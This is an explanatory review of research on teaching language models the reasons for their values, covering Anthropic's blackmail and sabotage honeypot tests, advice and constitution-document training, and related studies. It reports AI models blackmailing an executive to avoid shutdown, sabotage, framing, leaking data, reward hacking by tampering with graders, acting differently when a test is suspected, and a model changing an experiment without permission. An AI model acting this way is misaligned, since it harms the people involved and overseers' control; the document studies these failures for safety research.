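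Faithfulness still affects what researchers can learn from a rationale. If a model's rationales are known to be faithful and it writes that a full hand is not empty, that is evidence that it used this idea on that question. Researchers would need to test it on other questions to show that it uses the idea wherever it applies. If the rationales are not faithful, the remark shows only that the model can write it.

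Practice at writing explanations doesn't seem to make them faithful. Before any special training, Qwen3-8B had presumably seen a vast number of explanations. Yet when Guo and colleagues gave it a few examples and asked how its answer would change without the cue, it was right only 14% to 18% of the time. Some of those failures came from confusion about the answer format, since on the nonsense questions it often gave the hinted option instead of its original choice.

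## Teaching a model the reasons for its values

Developers also shape a model's behavior with training examples, which may or may not include reasons. Suppose the examples show an AI agent declining a chance to blackmail someone. Many rules fit this behavior, such as never coercing people or never mentioning affairs in an email, and they lead to different actions in a new situation. Including reasons might make the model more likely to learn the broader rule, much as explanations determined which feature the small agents in the confounded rooms used.

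The most detailed report on this is *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. They found that training on examples of right conduct helped only a little, while training on responses that also reasoned about ethics helped a lot.

### Blackmail as a test

The tests grew out of Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment*, which placed 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces. In the best-known scenario, the model plays Alex, an AI agent that handles a company's email and is instructed to serve American interests. From the emails, it learns that the company is moving in a more global direction, that an executive named Kyle plans to shut Alex down at five o'clock, and that Kyle is having an affair. The emails also imply that honest persuasion has failed and that Alex can't reach anyone who could overrule Kyle.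 Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4 in 79%.

Kutasov and colleagues averaged the results of three such tests, which they call honeypots, in which the model can blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Most of their experiments used Sonnet 4, whose pretraining ended before the 2025 study came out, so its pretraining data could not have included descriptions of the scenarios.

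They attribute the misconduct mainly to a gap in safety training, which at the time consisted mostly of ordinary chats and did not cover agents that use tools. They think a model in an unfamiliar role falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, including from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more in a sabotage test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

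### Right conduct, with more and less deliberation

The researchers first had Claude write dilemmas similar to the tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts, or 30 million tokens, in which the model did not take the unethical option. Training Sonnet 4 on these reduced its rate of misaligned actions only from 22% to 15%.

They then had the model respond to such dilemmas with an extra instruction in the prompt. The most effective version told it to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, avoid deception, follow established rules and leave final decisions to humans. The researchers deleted the instruction before training and again kept only transcripts in which the model behaved well. In these responses, the model deliberated more about ethics, and training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. With about 85 million tokens of such data, it fell to about 1%. The pattern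 was similar when every training set had 8,000 transcripts, so the difference wasn't due to the number of examples.

But both sets contained reasons. In a transcript from the first set, an AI that assesses boat damage has a chance to sabotage a rival system but declines because doing so would compromise its integrity and create unpredictable risks. In the transcript from the better set, the model lists its ethical obligations at greater length, and it also plans to document the problem openly, object to an unfair rule and look for proper channels. The second response therefore shows better conduct as well as giving more reasons.

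*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, says the researchers rewrote the responses to include deliberation, which could have left the conduct in them unchanged. But according to the technical account, the model wrote new responses under an instruction that also told it how to act.

### Advice instead of action

The more surprising result came from a set of only 3 million tokens, in which the user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. In an example the researchers chose at random, a security architect for a power grid asks about a rule that requires human approval for any defensive measure affecting more than 10% of the network. Attacks now move faster than approvals. Claude declines to recommend a new threshold, because that decision belongs to people who know the grid and are responsible for it. It suggests automating measures that are easy to reverse and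 finding out why an earlier automatic response cut off 47,000 customers.

Kutasov and colleagues produced the data in six steps, using Claude throughout:

1. Divide Claude's constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should think and behave, into smaller sections.
2. Invent situations in which a user needs help with a difficult problem.
3. Draft the user's request.
4. Review and rewrite the request.
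5. Generate a response, with an added instruction to follow the constitution.
6. Review the conversation alongside the relevant section of the constitution, and rewrite the response to match it as closely as possible.

The table compares the main training sets.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| No additional data | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, right conduct | 15% |
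| Dilemmas like the tests, more ethical reasoning | about 3% |
| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice, without the final rewrite of the response | 19% |
| Advice, without the rewrite of the request | 2% |
| Advice, all six steps | about 1% |

(The introduction to the technical account gives the last figure as zero.)

The advice set worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that was made to resemble the tests. It also led to the best overall score on a broader automated audit, whereas training on the test-like dilemmas had not reduced misconduct on held-out audits. This is good evidence of transfer, because in the advice chats the model has no tools, nobody threatens to shut it down, and someone else has to act.

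The two tasks are more closely related than they look, though. To generate the advice data, the researchers first described the behaviour that worried them, a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests, and asked for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid example supports human control over automated systems, which an agent facing shutdown must also accept. A test of whether a model has acquired a value needs this kind of link between the training and test tasks, but the results are weaker evidence about values that the data did not target.

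The final rewrite was clearly the crucial step, but its effect may not have come from better reasons. The responses before the rewrite came from a model already instructed to follow the constitution, so they presumably explained their advice too, yet training on them hardly helped. The rewrite could have improved the reasons, the advice itself or the tone, and the ablation can't show which mattered.

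Sonnet 4 may also have learned to deliberate more before acting, using values it already had. In one example from before the new training, the model writes that its plan "could be considered blackmail" but goes ahead because the stakes are high. After the advice training, it works through five options, rejects threatening Kyle as manipulative and accepts the shutdown as a legitimate decision. Writing this out may have led it to the better choice, though faithfulness tests would be needed to check whether the written reasons are the ones it acted on. Kutasov and colleagues report no test in which the trained model had to act without first writing out its reasoning.

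### Documents about Claude's constitution

They also tried teaching the constitution through model-written documents that resemble ordinary pretraining text, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. Some discussed the constitution directly. Others were stories about AIs that behave well, and the narration gave the AI's reasons as well as its actions. Many stories showed an AI setting boundaries or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and they were not specifically about blackmail.

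A model trained on a large set of documents and stories, then on ordinary chat data, had a blackmail rate of 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. In a separate comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. The researchers don't know what made the stories work, and acknowledge any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have been enough.

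A model could learn to recite the constitution without following it. To check for this, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on different mixes and amounts of documents. Models that recalled the constitution better also gave better answers to open-ended questions about values and blackmailed less often. The researchers conclude that the models were "somewhat internalizing the content". However, training on more documents could have improved each of the three measures independently. In a later experiment, RL improved recall of the constitution without improving the open-ended answers.

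Models also answered "what does Claude think" and "what do you think" differently, and the difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5, a later model. Kutasov and colleagues take this to mean that the model does not fully identify with the Claude character. It can learn what Claude is supposed to value, as it might learn about a character in a novel, without always answering from those values itself.

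The benefits survived further training. The researchers trained four versions of a smaller model with RL aimed at preventing harmful behaviour, and the versions that had behaved better beforehand still behaved better afterwards.

### Changing behaviour without giving reasons

A change in behaviour after reading about values doesn't show that a model understood the reasons for them. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on two sets of invented documents. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, for example by tampering with the program that grades one's code. One set described Claude as prone to reward hacking, the other said it never does it, and neither contained demonstrations.

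The largest model's rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. A separate Haiku model showed a similar pattern, but one of the other models did not get worse after the first set and another did not get better after the second. Realistic further training removed almost all of the most harmful effects and weakened the others. Hu and colleagues present the results as preliminary.

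These documents discussed reward hacking at length, so they may well have contained reasons. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a simpler case, in which other researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of this behavior and no reason for it.

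Marks and colleagues explain such results by treating the assistant as a character that the model has learned to write. Each training example is evidence about what the character is like. A model trained to insert security flaws into code can become malicious in other ways, but not if the training prompts ask for insecure code, because then the character is only doing as asked. On this account, training on thoughtful advice makes the character seem more conscientious, and a conscientious character doesn't blackmail people. The reasons help because they suggest what kind of person would give them, whether or not the model can apply them to a new case.

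Another result from Kutasov and colleagues fits this account. Misconduct fell further when they put an instruction to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses in the training data. The instruction contained no moral reasons, but good conduct despite it is stronger evidence about the character.

The way researchers generate examples can also leave traces that are hard to see. In *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, Dixit (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on sequences of tool calls with no written reasoning, then ran tests from the 2025 Anthropic study. The table shows how often the model leaked confidential information.

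| Training data | Leaks |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| Sequences with harmful actions | 24.9% |
| The same sequences with the harmful actions removed | 24.6% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.5% |
| Harmless from the start, written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.0% |

Removing the harmful actions made no real difference, so something else in the sequences must have caused the effect. Kutasov and colleagues generated their better examples under an instruction that they later deleted, and that instruction may have changed more in the examples than the stated reasons. Dixit tested only one model, with a single prompt for each scenario, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

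Training can improve a model's behavior broadly without giving it written reasons to copy. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) devoted 5% of a model's RL to conversations in which they rewarded traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary RL on 44 of 53 independent evaluations. When all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations in other areas. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

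The improvement depended on what was rewarded, because the same conversations with a reward for general helpfulness brought no significant gains. More frequent refusals don't explain the improvement, since it remained in cases where neither model refused. The model improved without example texts that explained its values, though it may still have learned to give reasons, because some of the rewarded traits involve being open about one's reasoning.

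*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason not to assume that models generalise from the meaning of a value as a person would. The researchers trained models on individual values from Anthropic's constitution and measured how this affected the others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values hardly predicted whether training on one would strengthen the other (correlation 0.05). Similarity in the models' internal activity when applying the values predicted it better (0.45). The training used examples of behaviour, so the study doesn't show whether training on explanations would make the effects follow the descriptions more closely.

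### Whether the model knows it is in a test

In the 2025 study, Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test than when it said the situation was real. Training might therefore lower the measured rate of misbehavior by making the model better at spotting tests. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns of this risk when training on honeypots or on examples that superficially resemble them. The advice data look quite different from the tests, so this explanation is less likely for training on that data, though still possible.

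According to a May 2026 report from Anthropic, every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward had scored zero on the blackmail test. Some of these scores aren't evidence for teaching reasons, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had trained on dilemmas like the test. Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

Even Opus 4.5 did not behave well in every test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which an AI agent objects to an experiment it is helping to run. Opus 4.5 blocked or changed the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, though it told the team what it had done. The researchers were looking for failures and had refined the scenario partly by trying it on this model, so the rate is weak evidence of how the model behaves in normal use. Still, in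 those 8 runs the model was honest about its actions but did not leave the decision to the people in charge, although its training had promoted both.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover only a few scenarios and that Claude might take harmful actions in others. They worked mainly with Anthropic's small and mid-sized models, and they don't know how well the methods will carry over to more capable models or to other companies' training. They don't expect the methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its RL rewards cheating. They also can't fully explain why the methods work. Conduct improved faster when they added tool descriptions to some of their RL tasks, even though the tools were never useful, so part of the benefit may come from more varied training data.

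### Evidence from outside Anthropic

The closest outside test of the document training gave mostly negative results. OpenAI trained one model on 230,000 documents about AIs that chose the right action in fictional dilemmas. The documents also explained why the AIs avoided the alternative. A second model was trained on documents about AIs that chose wrongly. After further training in reasoning, both models matched or beat a third model, trained without the documents, on tests in chat. None of the three did clearly better when acting as an agent. The documents about good behaviour led to less blackmail than those about bad behaviour, but the documents about bad behaviour worked better on a benchmark of concern for human well-being, perhaps because they drew the model's attention to the issue.

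OpenAI's experiment was not a replication of Anthropic's, because its documents were not about a constitution and its later training did not include safety training. That training was mainly on mathematics, coding and question answering, whereas Anthropic's gains survived RL that rewarded harmless behaviour.

*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Fine-tuning a model on examples that followed a constitution made it safer, even in categories of harm left out of the training. The paper compares the fine-tuned model with the same model before this fine-tuning, so the result doesn't separate the effect of reasons from the effect of good examples.

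Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have repeated the advice experiment. A direct test of the reasons would keep the conduct in each example but remove the reasons, swap them between examples or replace them with bad ones, as researchers have done with mathematical traces. If a model trained on swapped reasons behaved just as well, the improvement would have to come from something else, such as the example of a conscientious assistant.
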